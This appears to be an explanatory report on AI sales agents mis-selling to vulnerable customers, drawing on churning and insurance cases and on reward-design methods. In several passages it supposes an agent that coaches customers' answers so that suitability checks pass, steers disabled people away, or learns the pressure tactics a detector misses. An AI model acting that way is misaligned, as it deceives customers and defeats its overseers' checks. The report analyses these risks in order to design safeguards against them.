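| Doing nothing | She keeps her access to the money and pays no new charge | Software can list it; a person must weigh it |
| Written reason | A higher interest rate, which doesn't answer her need for cash | Software can trace the facts; a person must judge the reason |

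The second line of the procedure forbids the sale. In the original call, the agent would have had to stop even earlier, because it never asked whether she might need the money, and the procedure requires that fact.

Her age alone doesn't determine whether the exchange is suitable. Suppose a 79-year-old man with a good memory holds the same annuity and has $300,000 in a savings account, more than enough to pay for care. The exchange could be suitable for him if he wants the extra interest and no cheaper product offers as much.

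Software is good at checking dates and amounts and finding missing answers. Missouri's rule allows insurers to screen sales electronically and send only selected ones for further review, although they must have procedures for reviewing every recommendation before they issue an annuity. Other parts of the procedure call for judgement, such as deciding whether a benefit is substantial, whether a stated objective is really the customer's own, and whether she has understood. A second language model can give an opinion on these questions, but the judge models that Jiang and colleagues tested were wrong about exploitation too often for a deployer to rely on one alone.

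### Coached answers

A procedure that depends on the customer's answers gives the agent a reason to influence those answers. An agent could ask the widow, "When might you next need to take money out of this annuity?" It could also ask, "You're not planning to touch this money for a while, are you?" The second question suggests the answer that lets the sale go ahead, and a customer who is no longer following the conversation will probably agree. The form then records a time horizon of more than eight years, and the sale passes every automatic check.

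Adding a suitability check to a sales reward can make this worse. The reward becomes

$$R = \text{commission} \times \mathbf{1}[\text{the sale closes}] \times \mathbf{1}[\text{the recorded answers pass}]$$

and the agent can raise it by finding suitable customers or by making unsuitable ones look suitable on the form. Suppose 100 customers are willing to buy, and 20 of them would say, if asked neutrally, that they may need the money soon. Neutral questions lead to 80 sales. If leading questions cut the 20 to 5, the agent makes 95. All 15 extra sales are to people whom the check was supposed to protect. Training on this reward would favour leading questions even if nobody taught the agent to ask them.

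The law only partly deals with false answers. In Missouri, a seller owes no duty of care if it unknowingly based its recommendation on materially inaccurate information from the customer. A deployer with a transcript of the leading question would struggle to claim that it didn't know. Missouri also forbids sellers to dissuade a customer from truthfully confirming her details when the insurer checks them, but that rule doesn't cover the original questions. Under the Consumer Duty, an adviser may rely on the objectives a customer has stated unless it knows, or should know, that they are manifestly out of date, inaccurate or incomplete.

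The best defence is to have a separate system with no stake in the sale ask the questions, instead of the agent that earns the reward. This system can use fixed wording, ask before anyone mentions a product, and store the customer's own words as well as a ticked box. The sales agent should not be able to edit the answers. If a person then phones the customer on another day and asks the same questions, differences between the two sets of answers may reveal coaching or confusion.

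A deployer can also measure coaching directly. It can randomly assign customers to the sales agent or the neutral questioner, then compare the share of each group who say they may need their money soon. If 20% say so to the neutral questioner and 5% to the agent, the agent is changing the answers. The comparison requires only the recorded answers, so it works even if nobody can tell which customers the agent misled.

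Even neutral questions won't help if the customer gives a wrong answer in good faith. The widow may have forgotten a conversation with her doctor about moving into care, and say she won't need the money for years. Some conditions should therefore rest on records rather than on her answers. For example, a deployer could cap the share of a customer's savings that its agent may put into any product with a surrender charge. The cap would turn away some people who can spare the money, so they should be able to ask for a human review.

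## Replacement and churning: the cases and the measures they produced

Even a careful check on each sale can miss harm that builds up over many sales. A salesperson who earns commission can persuade the same customer to buy again and again, with a plausible reason each time. American courts dealt with this practice, called churning, decades before AI sales agents existed. The cases describe what salespeople did to customers who trusted them, and they produced measures that can reveal the pattern.

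### What a customer has to prove

In January 1971, Samuel Mihara, a 38-year-old engineer with about ten years' experience of investing, opened an account at the brokerage Dean Witter and invested $30,000. He was not an obviously vulnerable customer, but he relied heavily on the recommendations of his broker, George Gracis, who steered him into speculative shares, often with borrowed money. By May 1973 he had lost $46,464. A jury awarded him $24,600 in compensation and $68,666 in punitive damages, nearly all of it against the firm.

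The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the verdict in *Mihara v. Dean Witter & Co* (1980). It held that a customer who claims churning must prove three things:

- The trading was excessive in light of the customer's investment objectives.
- The broker controlled the trading. The customer may have approved every trade, because routinely following the broker's recommendations is enough.
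- The broker intended to defraud the customer, or showed wilful and reckless disregard for his interests.

The SEC has used the same three elements. Brokers rarely admit to the third, so customers usually have to prove it from the pattern of trading. In 1971, Mihara held half of his securities for 15 days or less. One of his expert witnesses, a former SEC lawyer, testified that brokers who churn typically trade heavily at first and slow down once they have earned their commissions. Gracis earned most of his $12,672 in commissions early on.

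Under Regulation Best Interest, regulators can now act against a broker for an excessive series of recommendations to an individual investor without proving control or intent. Customers can't sue under the regulation, so the older test still matters for their claims.

### Turnover and cost-to-equity

Two ratios help to show whether trading was excessive:

$$\text{turnover} = \frac{\text{purchases in a year}}{\text{average account value}} \qquad\qquad \text{cost-to-equity} = \frac{\text{costs in a year}}{\text{average account value}}$$

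Costs include commissions, fees and interest on borrowed money. Suppose an account is worth $100,000 on average over a year. The broker buys $600,000 of securities for it, and the customer pays $20,000 in costs. Turnover is 6, so the broker has in effect replaced the whole account every two months. Cost-to-equity is 20%, so the investments must earn 20% that year before the customer makes any money.

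These figures are also the customary warning levels. In Mihara's case, the Ninth Circuit noted that courts and commentators had treated a yearly turnover of six as a sign of excessive trading, though it said there was no clear line. Regulators commonly treat a cost-to-equity ratio above 20% as another sign.

Turnover depends on the period measured. Mihara's was 9.3 in 1971, 3.4 in 1972 and 0.3 in the first half of 1973, which averages about 5.5 a year, just under the warning level. The right level also depends on the customer. A rich speculator may want to turn over an account six times in a year, but that could ruin someone who lives on her savings. The two ratios can also give different results, because frequent trading costs little when commissions are low, and even a single purchase can cost a lot when they are high.

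A broker can't defend churning by showing that the customer made money. In *Nesbit v. McNeil*, as summarized by Casebriefs, a customer's investments grew from about $210,000 to $400,000 while the broker made more than 1,000 trades and charged $250,000 in commissions. The gains did not cancel out the excess commissions.

### Ten thousand trades for a widow

Bertha Hecht had been a housekeeper and tutor for most of her life. Her husband died in 1955 and left her securities worth about half a million dollars. Asa Wilder, a broker who had known him, befriended her. In 1957, when she was about 66, Wilder moved to the brokerage Harris, Upham, and her account went with him. He called her almost every business morning and visited at least once a week.

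Over the next seven years Wilder made more than 10,000 trades for her, according to *Hecht v. Harris, Upham & Co* (1968), the decision of the federal trial court in San Francisco. The account fell from about $533,000 to $251,000 while securities generally rose. If Wilder had left the original investments alone, they would have been worth about $1,027,000. Hecht withdrew a net $88,000, but used $64,000 of that to pay taxes on gains from the trading. She paid $232,000 in commissions, markups and interest.

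Averaged over the whole period, neither the turnover of her securities nor her cost-to-equity ratio reached the customary warning levels. By the opposing lawyers' calculations, Wilder turned over her securities between 8 and 11.5 times in nearly seven years, or less than twice a year. Her costs averaged about $34,000 a year, roughly 9% of the average of the account's opening and closing values. But the judge looked at the account as a whole. Wilder had sold 82% of the securities within a year of buying them, and total costs came to about 40% of the account's size.

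About 9,000 of the trades were in commodities, a risky market that Hecht barely understood. The turnover in this part of the account was a clear warning sign. On an assumed average investment of about $35,000, Wilder turned it over about 2,500 times, counting both purchases and sales. The judge found that Wilder had encouraged her to trade commodities only to generate more commission.

Hecht received a slip confirming each trade and a monthly statement. She sorted the slips into purchases and sales and discussed them with Wilder, who then took them away. He also gave her yearly summaries with headings such as "Total Gain". The judge found that she knew she was paying commission but couldn't tell whether the trading was excessive. The widow in the running case is in a similar position if an agent reads out the new surrender charges and she can't work out what they mean for her.

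The judge did not let Hecht argue that the investments were unsuitable, because she had accepted the slips for years without complaint. She could still claim for excessive trading because she hadn't been able to recognize it. In *Hecht v. Harris, Upham & Co* (1970), the Ninth Circuit upheld both rulings but reduced her award from $439,520 to $296,520 plus interest. The reduced award covered her trading costs and $64,520 for securities that Wilder had taken for himself, but not the growth she had missed.

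### Supervisors who saw the warnings

The courts also held Harris, Upham liable, because it had failed to supervise Wilder and had profited from what he did. Hecht's account made up less than 0.1% of the San Francisco office's accounts but produced 4.7% of its income. The partner who approved the account had never met her, and the form for new customers had no space for age or finances. The firm gave Wilder a raise and two $5,000 bonuses while he was trading her account, and cut his salary three months after she left.

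The gap between those two shares was a clear warning, and it was in the firm's own records. The same comparison can reveal a sales agent that targets a few people. In the invented example of 10,000 customers, the 200 whom the agent presses make up 2% of customers but almost 11% of sales.

Automatic warnings protect customers only if the person who receives them has a reason to act on them. Dean Witter's computer produced a report whenever an account had 15 or more trades, or $1,000 or more in commissions, in a month. It missed 33 transactions in Mihara's account in March 1971 but flagged the account in April and May. The office manager received the reports, and Mihara complained to him in person several times. The manager said he was "on top" of the account, but its handling did not improve.

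### How Prudential's old policies paid for new ones

A whole-life insurance policy builds up savings, called cash value, which the owner can withdraw or borrow against. In the 1990s, customers sued Prudential, then the largest American life insurer, over sales that drained these savings. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey's *In Re the Prudential Ins. Co. of America* (1997) set out the scheme they alleged:

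1. Salespeople used Prudential's records to find customers whose old policies had built up cash value, and targeted elderly people in particular.
2. They offered more cover for little or no extra money, saying that dividends from the old policies would pay for it.
3. The customer signed a blank form, and the salesperson filled in the section that requested a loan against an old policy.
4. The loan paid the premiums on the new policy, so for several years the customer seemed to have extra cover for nothing.
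5. When the cash value ran out, Prudential asked for premiums. If the customer couldn't pay, the policies lapsed.

The salesperson earned a large commission on the first year's premium. Customers also alleged that Prudential recorded replacements as new policies, which allowed higher commissions and fees.

Keith Nicholson, a brick mason, had four old policies worth about $30,000 in total when a salesperson offered him another $100,000 of cover. He signed blank forms. Prudential later sent notices that someone had taken out loans and that the new policy had lapsed, but when the Nicholsons asked about this, the company told them to ignore the notices. After he died in 1994, his widow learned that his cover had shrunk from $130,376 to $22,514, according to the complaint.

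Many customers had received warnings. Prudential sent notices of the loans and had a form explaining that replacement is not usually in a customer's interest. But customers alleged that salespeople routinely failed to hand over the form, and that Prudential trained salespeople to say the notices were a mistake or to promise to take care of them. In this case and Hecht's, the customer relied on the salesperson to explain documents that could have revealed the salesperson's misconduct. A deployer that lets its sales agent answer questions about a warning letter would recreate this problem.

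### What regulators found and what Prudential paid

Prudential settled the case, so no trial tested all of these details. But a task force of regulators from 30 states and other jurisdictions reached similar conclusions about the company as a whole. It interviewed 283 salespeople and 27 sales managers, and its July 1996 report found widespread evidence of fraudulent selling and inadequate supervision, according to the Third Circuit's *In re The Prudential Insurance Company of America Sales Practices Litigation* (1998). Prudential had known of improper sales and often failed to investigate them properly or discipline anyone effectively.

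The task force also concluded that some of the sales had not been fraudulent or improper, and that it was hard to tell which customers had been harmed. It therefore recommended contacting everyone who might have been. The settlement covered about 8 million customers and 10.7 million policies.

Reviewers scored each customer's claim from 0 to 3 and could take into account that the customer had been over 60 at the time of sale. Only scores of 2 or 3 brought compensation. Customers with weaker evidence could choose remedies such as a cheap loan or a discounted policy.

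The regulators recommended a $35 million fine, to be shared among the states. In the settlement, Prudential guaranteed customers at least $410 million, and more if enough of them had valid claims. Missouri Digital News reported in 1996 that the total repaid could exceed $1 billion.

Other insurers had similar problems. A speaker at a 1996 Society of Actuaries meeting said that Metropolitan Life had paid a $20 million fine. He added that Metropolitan, New York Life and Prudential had each set aside more than $100 million to cancel sales and repay customers.

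Prudential could apparently have stopped the churning much earlier. In 1984 its auditors designed a computer system to detect it, and when they tested the system in the Minneapolis office, sales plummeted. Customers alleged that the company then left the problem to its marketing department, which did nothing, and reassigned the people who had reported it. If that account is right, a good part of the office's sales had depended on churning. A deployer should likewise be prepared for an effective safeguard to lower its sales agent's conversion rate, and shouldn't treat the drop as proof that the safeguard is faulty.

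### The widow's exchange in dollars

Turnover and cost-to-equity are of little use for annuities. If the widow exchanges her $100,000 annuity once, turnover for the year is 1. If agents persuaded her to exchange it every four years, turnover would average 0.25, although the deployer would collect about $7,000 each time. Cost-to-equity might be close to zero in the year of the exchange, because the insurer pays the commission without billing her. The insurer recovers the money gradually from what it earns on her savings, and from the surrender charge if she leaves early.

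Regulation Best Interest does not cover her annuity either. It applies to variable annuities, whose value depends on investments, while hers pays interest set by the insurer.

Under the earlier figures, the new annuity pays 0.75 percentage points more interest a year and has a 7% surrender charge in the second year. Those figures leave out fees and guarantees, which an exchange often changes. Suppose the new annuity charges $300 a year for an optional death benefit, and guarantees its rate for only three years and at least 1% after that, while the old one pays 3% a year and guarantees never to pay less. Eighteen months after the exchange, the widow needs $40,000 for care.

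| Item | Old annuity | New annuity |
|---|---|---|
| Commission to the deployer | $0 | $7,000 |
| Extra interest over 18 months | $0 | $1,125 |
| Fees over 18 months | $0 | −$450 |
| Surrender charge on $40,000 | $0 | −$2,800 |
| **Her gain or loss from the exchange** | | **−$2,125** |
| Charge if she also needs the other $60,000 | $0 | −$4,200 |
| Guaranteed interest rate after three years | 3% | 1% |

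After the surrender charge, her $40,000 withdrawal leaves $37,200 for the care home. To pay the full $40,000, she would have to take out about $43,000. Many annuities let the owner withdraw 10% a year without a surrender charge. With that allowance, the charge would fall to $2,100 and her loss to $1,425.

The lost guarantee costs her nothing in the first 18 months, but it could eventually cost her more than the surrender charge on her withdrawal. If interest rates fell and the insurer cut the new annuity's rate to 1%, she would earn $2,000 a year less than under the old guarantee for every $100,000 still in the annuity.

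### When a replacement helps the customer

The Prudential complaint gives three reasons why replacing life insurance usually isn't good for the customer. The customer is older or less healthy and so pays more, she pays the start-up costs a second time, and the new policy may restart the period in which the insurer can contest claims. A replacement can still be worthwhile if these drawbacks don't apply or something outweighs them. For example, someone who has quit smoking since buying a policy may now qualify for much cheaper cover.

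The best reason to replace an annuity is often lower fees. Suppose a customer pays 2% a year on a $100,000 annuity whose surrender period has ended. Moving to a similar one that charges 0.5% would save her about $1,500 a year, and she could still withdraw her money freely if the new annuity had no surrender charge. She might also reasonably leave an insurer that is in financial trouble. A deployer that banned its sales agent from proposing any replacement would deny customers these benefits.

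But an agent trained on commission may never suggest the best replacement. Annuities with low fees and no surrender charge often pay little or no commission, so the agent would get little or no reward for selling one. A check for harmful replacements would therefore miss an agent's failure to recommend helpful ones.

### Brokers accused of turning disabled people away

In the cases so far, the harm came from selling too much. In a current American case, the government alleges that insurers also paid brokers to keep some people out of their plans. Medicare covers older people and some disabled people under 65. Members can use the public plan or choose a private alternative called Medicare Advantage. About a third of members seek help with these choices, according to Fortune (2025).

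In May 2025, the Justice Department sued the insurers Aetna, Elevance Health and Humana and the brokers eHealth, GoHealth and SelectQuote. It alleges that from 2016 to at least 2021 the insurers paid the brokers hundreds of millions of dollars in illegal kickbacks for enrolling people in their plans. Bloomberg Law's *Medicare Advantage Giants Fail to Escape Broker Kickback Case* (2026) reports that the brokers allegedly told customers they were "carrier agnostic", meaning they didn't favour any insurer, while directing them to whichever one paid the brokers most. Bloomberg Tax's *US Claims Medicare Insurers, Brokers Used Illegal Kickbacks* (2025) reports that the brokers also allegedly told salespeople to sell plans based on the payments, and blocked sales of plans that didn't pay.

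The disability allegation is narrower. In his *Amended Complaint* (2025), the whistleblower Andrew Shea alleges that Aetna and Humana paid eHealth to steer disabled people away from their plans, and threatened to withhold payment if eHealth didn't. The brokers point out in the *Broker Defendants Motion for Extension* (2026) that his original allegation concerned only disabled people under 65, some of the insurers and one broker.

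All the companies deny the allegations, according to KFF Health News' *Trump's DOJ Accuses Medicare Advantage Insurers of Paying 'Kickbacks' to Brokers*. On March 25, 2026, a judge allowed seven of the government's eight claims to proceed, and Mondaq reported that the case would move on to the exchange of evidence. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations are true, but it accepted a new legal theory that connects disability discrimination with false claims for government money, as Silberberg, Ryzhova and Sheflin explain in *Federal Court Greenlights Novel FCA Theory Linking Disability Discrimination to False Claims*.

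In April, the companies asked the judge to reconsider four of the seven claims. They argue in the *Defendants' Motion for Partial Reconsideration* (2026) that a Medicare Advantage plan is not an "item" or "service" under the kickback law.

An AI sales agent could learn to turn people away without being told to. If its reward rises with the profit from each customer, signing up disabled people who need expensive care may lower its score. It could discourage them by being slow or unhelpful, or by talking mostly about what a plan doesn't cover. These calls would look like ordinary failed sales, and an audit of completed sales only would miss them.

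Federal regulators have accused a telemarketing company of selling $91 million of fake health plans, according to Law360's *Health Co. Nears Deal To End Telemarketing Co. Breach Fight*. The company's separate contract lawsuit was close to a settlement, but settling it would not decide whether the regulators' accusation is true.

The government also tried to reduce fraud by refusing to register any new brokers, honest or not, on its health insurance marketplaces. In November 2026, a federal judge lifted the freeze after agreeing that it would cause brokers irreparable harm (Hughes, 2026, *Judge sides with ACA brokers, lifts moratorium on new registrations*).

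### What carries over to AI sales agents

In all of these cases, someone reviewing one transaction or call at a time could have missed the harm. A single trade for Hecht, a loan against one Prudential policy or a disabled caller who didn't enrol might each have had an innocent explanation. A reviewer who approves a sales agent's calls one by one could miss harm in the same way. To see a pattern, the deployer has to compare customers, including people who didn't buy, and follow each of them over time.

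The customers' consent was also a poor guide to what they understood. Hecht knew about her trades, and Nicholson signed his forms. An AI sales agent can collect a recorded "yes" after every sentence of a disclosure, but that doesn't show that the customer can explain what she agreed to.

Finally, the people in charge often had a financial reason not to intervene. The same can happen with an AI sales agent if the team that receives the warnings also has to raise the conversion rate. Dean Witter's experience shows that an automatic alarm won't solve this problem on its own.

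Unlike with these salespeople, the deployer of an AI sales agent can keep a complete record of what the agent said. Mihara and Gracis gave conflicting accounts of their first meeting, where they discussed Mihara's investment goals. Wilder took away Hecht's slips, and customers accused Prudential of destroying documents. With an AI agent, nobody has to rely on memory if the deployer keeps the transcripts and the customer's answers, and records which version of the agent was in use.

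The other difference is that one fault can affect far more people. Wilder could telephone only a limited number of widows each morning. The Prudential task force found little consistency in how the company trained its salespeople, so how customers were treated probably depended a good deal on who called them. Every copy of an AI sales agent has the same selling strategy, so a fault that makes it mis-sell to 2% of its customers will harm 20,000 people in a million calls, perhaps within weeks. But the deployer can correct every copy at once and search the transcripts for the people affected, whereas Prudential had to write to 8 million customers because nobody could tell which of them it had harmed.

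## Choosing what the agent is rewarded for

A deployer can change its sales agent most by changing the score the agent learns from. The seven main objectives range from rewarding sales alone to not training on sales at all.

We can compare these objectives using the example of 10,000 customers. An honest agent sells to 10% of customers. An agent that presses only the 200 who struggle to resist sells to 60% of them, or 120 people. For simplicity, we assume that all 120 sales are mis-sales and that every honest sale is sound. An objective passes the test if the agent scores less by pressing the 200 than by being honest with them.

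### Written rules around a sales reward

The cheapest choice is to keep the sales reward and write rules into the agent's instructions, such as "never hurry a customer":

$$R = c \times \mathbf{1}[\text{the sale closes}]$$

Here *c* is the commission. Anyone can read the rules, and the deployer can change them in minutes. Written rules may have helped restrain Tannenbaum's agent Javo, but agents in the SalesLLM tests broke theirs.

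This approach is weak because the rules don't affect the score. When an agent breaks a rule and closes the sale, training makes it more likely to do the same again. In the example, pressing one of the 200 earns 0.6 commissions on average and being honest earns 0.1, regardless of the instructions. Written rules work best where software can block a violation, such as a discount above the permitted maximum. A rule such as "never hurry a customer" is much harder to enforce.

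Regulators restrict how human salespeople are paid as well as what they say. American rules limit sales contests and quotas, and a British rule, SYSC 19F.2, forbids paying insurance sellers in ways that conflict with the customer's best interests.

Quotas are especially dangerous because they can make one sale worth far more than the rest. Suppose an agent earns a bonus worth 50 commissions for its 1,001st sale of the month, and honest selling brings in only 1,000. The agent then has a very strong reason to pressure one more customer. A deployer creates a similar incentive if it tests several versions of an agent and discards every version that misses a conversion target.

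### Ending calls for the seller's benefit

Whether a call-ending agent protects customers depends on what it is rewarded for. The one built by Manzoor and colleagues is rewarded for sales, minus the value of the time spent on calls. Calls lasted 195 seconds on average and 5.5% ended in a sale, so each extra minute reduces the reward by about 0.017 of a sale. The agent gains by staying on the line only if doing so adds more than that per minute to the call's expected sales.

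The version that could end calls after 30, 60 or 90 seconds would have cut total call time by 54%. If salespeople had spent the saved time on new calls, expected sales would have risen by 37%. Many uninterested people would also have avoided a long pitch, which the firm suggested could improve customer satisfaction. But the agent earns no reward for ending a call because the product is wrong for the customer. In the example, a customer under pressure is six times as likely to buy as an ordinary one, so the agent would be least likely to end a call with her.

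The firm chooses the rewards for waiting and quitting, so it could give the agent credit for ending a call with someone who shouldn't buy. For the 200, that credit would have to exceed the 0.6 commissions that pressure earns. But an ordinary call is worth only 0.1 commissions, so an agent that could claim the credit freely would hang up on everyone. A separate system has to decide that the product is unsuitable before the agent gets the credit.

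### A penalty for detected harm

The deployer can also subtract a penalty *P* whenever it detects a mis-sale:

$$R = c \times \mathbf{1}[\text{the sale closes}] - P \times \mathbf{1}[\text{harm detected}]$$

If the deployer detects a share *d* of mis-sales, each sale made by pressure is worth *c* − *dP* on average. Pressing the 200 stops paying when

$$0.60\,(c - dP) < 0.10\,c$$

Rearranging gives

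$$P > \frac{0.50}{0.60} \times \frac{c}{d} \approx 0.83\,\frac{c}{d}$$

If the deployer detects 5% of mis-sales, the penalty must exceed about 17 commissions. For the widow's exchange, with its $7,000 commission, that is about $117,000, more than her whole annuity. A penalty that only cancels the commission, which many people might think fair, is far too small.

A penalty in a training score costs the deployer no money, so the deployer can make it as large as they like. But a large penalty also punishes the agent heavily for honest sales that the detector wrongly flags. If the penalty is 17 commissions and the detector wrongly flags 6% of honest sales, an honest sale is worth nothing to the agent on average. The agent might then stop selling, or avoid customers who tend to set off false alarms, such as people who ask it to repeat things. Even the best judge models that Jiang and colleagues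 tested were wrong about a fifth of the time.

The detection rate can also fall during training, because the agent gets more reward from the kinds of pressure that the detector misses. The filter in the booking experiment had this effect. If detection drops from 5% to 1%, the necessary penalty rises from 17 commissions to 83. A deployer should therefore base the penalty on the detection rate after training, which is likely to be lower than the rate before training.

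### Counting only the sales that last

Another way to score a sale, and one that needs no judge of conversations, is to wait and see whether it lasts:

$$R = c \times \mathbf{1}[\text{in force and uncontested after time } T]$$

Insurers do something similar with human sellers. In Britain, the typical commission on term assurance (life cover for a fixed period) is £487 on a premium of £229 a year, according to the FCA's *Intermediated distribution, remuneration and consumer outcomes* (2026). The insurer usually pays this upfront and claws part of it back if the customer cancels early. For example, a broker who received £400 with a four-year clawback would repay £300 if the customer left after one year.

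Clawback seems to restrain human sellers fairly well. If brokers were churning their customers, cancellations should jump as soon as the clawback period ended. The FCA found a jump of only about two percentage points, and churning probably didn't cause all of it, because people often review their cover when they renew a mortgage. The FCA estimated that churning might affect at most 16,000 to 19,000 customers, or about 0.1% of British policyholders. Clawback isn't the only restraint, since insurers also monitor brokers' cancellation rates and stop working with some whose rates are high.

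The FCA's *Pure Protection Market Study* (2026) ended in September without proposing broad new regulation. In November, the regulator said its findings "do not give a clean bill of health" to every commission arrangement, Professional Adviser reported.

Clawback can also lead to worse sales practices. An insurance industry group told the FCA that some brokers sell new policies to cover the commission they owe on cancelled ones. These new sales are often of lower quality, so more customers cancel and the debt grows. The group's members wrote off about £100 million of this debt between 2019 and July 2025. Much of it came from firms that sell by phone without giving advice, which are the closest human equivalent to many AI sales agents.

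The more serious problem for vulnerable customers is that a delayed reward relies on them to complain or cancel. Suppose 90% of honest sales last until the deadline, and let *s* be the share of pressured sales that do. Pressing the 200 stops paying only if

$$0.60\,s < 0.10 \times 0.90$$

so *s* must be below 15%. More than 85% of the people the agent pressed would have to cancel or complain in time. Customers with good memories might come close to that if the pressure was outrageous. The widow may not remember the call, and she may have no reason to think that anything is wrong. If she does notice in the second year, leaving will cost her a $7,000 surrender charge, so she may decide to stay. A delayed reward can therefore favour contracts that are expensive to leave.

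Rewarding the agent for sales that last could even make impaired customers look like the best ones. Ordinary customers sometimes cancel for good reasons, such as finding a cheaper policy. Someone who never checks her policies won't, so her purchases last longer and the agent gets more reward for selling to people like her. The FCA says that low cancellation rates together with high satisfaction are more likely to indicate a good match between customer and product. That is reasonable for most people, but a confused customer can be satisfied with a mis-sold policy for years.

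The delay also makes training difficult. *SalesLoop*'s developers retrain their system every month, so a result that takes four years would arrive 48 versions later. A shorter wait would speed up training but miss more of the harm.

### A limit on mis-sales

Constrained reinforcement learning trains a model to raise one score while keeping another below a limit. For a sales agent, this could mean the most sales possible without exceeding a certain rate of mis-sales:

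$$\max\; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[M] \le \ell$$

*R* is the sales reward, *M* equals 1 if a contact ends in a mis-sale and 0 if it doesn't, and ℓ is the limit. The symbol 𝔼 means the average over all contacts.

The usual way to train under such a limit is to combine the two scores in a formula called a Lagrangian. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives the version for chatbots that should be helpful without being harmful. Adapted to sales, it is

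$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[M] - \ell\big)$$

The multiplier λ is a penalty for each mis-sale, and the training process adjusts it. If the mis-sale rate is above the limit, λ rises, and each mis-sale reduces the agent's reward by more in the next round. If the rate is below the limit, λ falls, and can reach zero. The deployer doesn't have to guess the right penalty and can state the limit in terms that a manager or regulator will understand.

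The multiplier must still grow large enough to make pressure unprofitable. In the example, it must exceed 0.83 commissions if the deployer detects every mis-sale, and 17 if it detects 5% of them. Some methods cap the multiplier, including one in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026). At 5% detection, a cap below 17 commissions would leave pressure profitable however long the training ran.

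A deployer that can't retrain its vendor's model may still be able to use this approach. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and harm as the model writes its replies.

### Why the limit must apply to each group

A limit of 1.5% on the average mis-sale rate would not protect the 200 customers, because the 120 mis-sales are only 1.2% of all contacts. The multiplier would fall to zero, and the agent would again be rewarded only for sales. Under a stricter limit of 0.5%, the agent could still press 83 of the 200 customers and produce 50 mis-sales.

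Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, describe a related problem they call "safety compensation", in which very safe replies offset unsafe ones. They give each reply a harm score, and a score of zero or below counts as safe. If one reply scores −10 and another scores 5, the average is safe but the second reply isn't. In one experiment, they started with a model whose average score was within the limit, although nearly half its replies were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make it any safer. When they prevented the offsetting, the number of unsafe replies fell.

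Their remedy wouldn't be enough for the sales example. A contact without a mis-sale counts as zero, so it can't offset a mis-sale as a negative score would. The trouble is that 9,800 zeros dilute the average. One could forbid mis-sales completely, but an agent that can never be certain a sale is sound might then refuse to sell to anyone. A more practical answer is a separate limit for each group *g*:

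$$\mathbb{E}[M \mid g] \le \ell \quad \text{for every group } g$$

Each group then has its own multiplier, so good treatment of one group can't pay for bad treatment of another.

| When the agent presses the 200 only | All 10,000 | The 9,800 | The 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mis-sales | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| True mis-sale rate | 1.2% | 0% | 60% |
| Measured rate if the deployer detects 5% | 0.06% | 0% | 3% |
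| Within a limit of 1.5%? | Yes | Yes | No |

The agent would fail the group limit even if the deployer detected only 5% of mis-sales. If the deployer detected only 2%, the measured rate for the 200 would be 1.2%, and the agent would pass. The deployer should therefore estimate how many mis-sales it is missing and apply the limit to the estimated total.

Small groups also create a statistical problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that the standard method offers no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and proposes a method that offers one at a chosen level of confidence. To be 95% confident that a group's mis-sale rate is below 1.5%, a deployer would need to examine 199 randomly chosen contacts from that group and find no mis-sales. That is almost the whole group in the example, and one mis-sale would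 mean examining more.

It is just as important that the groups separate vulnerable customers from the rest, at least roughly. If half of the 200 are men and half of the 9,800 are too, men and women would each have a rate of 1.2%, and setting separate limits for them would reveal nothing. The deployer should also keep the group labels from the agent, which might use them to choose whom to pressure.

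### A gate the agent cannot influence

Instead of punishing mis-sales, a deployer can limit what the agent is able to sell. A separate system decides which offers are suitable for a customer, and the agent chooses among those:

$$\max\; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{with every offer in } S(x)$$

Here *x* stands for the recorded facts about the customer and *S*(*x*) for the set of suitable offers, which may be empty. The agent must have no influence over either, because if it asks the questions that establish these facts, it can coach the customer's answers.

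With a gate, the agent earns nothing by pressuring customers for whom no product is suitable. Suppose the gate blocks 190 of the 200 and lets 10 through by mistake. Pressuring those 10 would produce about 6 mis-sales, compared with 120 if the agent could pressure all 200. The deployer doesn't have to detect harm after each sale, but it relies on the gate having the right facts and rules.

British pension transfers show what can happen when advisers have a financial stake in the customer's decision. A defined benefit pension pays a guaranteed income for life, and some people can exchange it for a pot of money to invest. Anyone giving up guarantees worth more than £30,000 must take advice first. Many advisers used to charge only if the customer went ahead, an arrangement called contingent charging. Professional Adviser's *Contingent charging led to doubled rate of DB transfers* reports that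 68% of those advisers' clients transferred, compared with 28% of the clients of advisers who charged either way, based on figures obtained by the consultancy Lane Clark & Peacock. Some of that gap may be because people who had already decided to transfer chose advisers who charged only for transfers.

The FCA banned contingent charging, with some exceptions, from October 2020. Financial Planning Today reported that the number of people who took advice fell from 58,956 in the year before the ban to 9,239 in 2023–24, and transfers fell from 32,452 to 3,981. Transfers fell mainly because far fewer people took advice. The share of advised customers who transferred fell only from 55% to 43%.

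In the FCA's own evaluation, *Our ban on contingent charging and other remedies in 2020*, Bridger, Capuano and Finlayson (2025) list other likely causes, including lower transfer values, tougher supervision and bad publicity about unsuitable advice. They estimate that the ban reduced the number of firms giving this advice by about 195 by September 2022, but call that evidence inconclusive. The case still supports the precaution that whoever builds or runs the gate shouldn't earn more when it opens.

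A gate also leaves the agent free to steer customers toward whichever suitable product earns it the highest reward. According to the FCA, British broker networks have two remedies for this. Some equalize commission, so that a broker earns the same rate whichever insurer the customer chooses. Others cap commission and use any excess to reduce the customer's premium. A deployer can copy the first remedy by giving its agent the same reward for every suitable product. A flat amount is better than an equal percentage, which would still reward larger sales more. Even then, the agent could hound a customer into buying something suitable, so the deployer still needs to check how the agent sells.

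### Rewarding what happens to the customer

The most direct way to align the agent with the customer is to score it by how much the sale benefits her:

$$R = V_{\text{with}} - V_{\text{without}}$$

The two terms are the customer's position with the product and without it. Under the earlier figures, and ignoring fees, if the widow cashes in the whole new annuity after 18 months, she gains $1,125 in interest and pays a $7,000 surrender charge. The agent would score −$5,875 for making the sale and zero for ending the call, whereas a reward based on sales would give it no reason to decline a bad sale.

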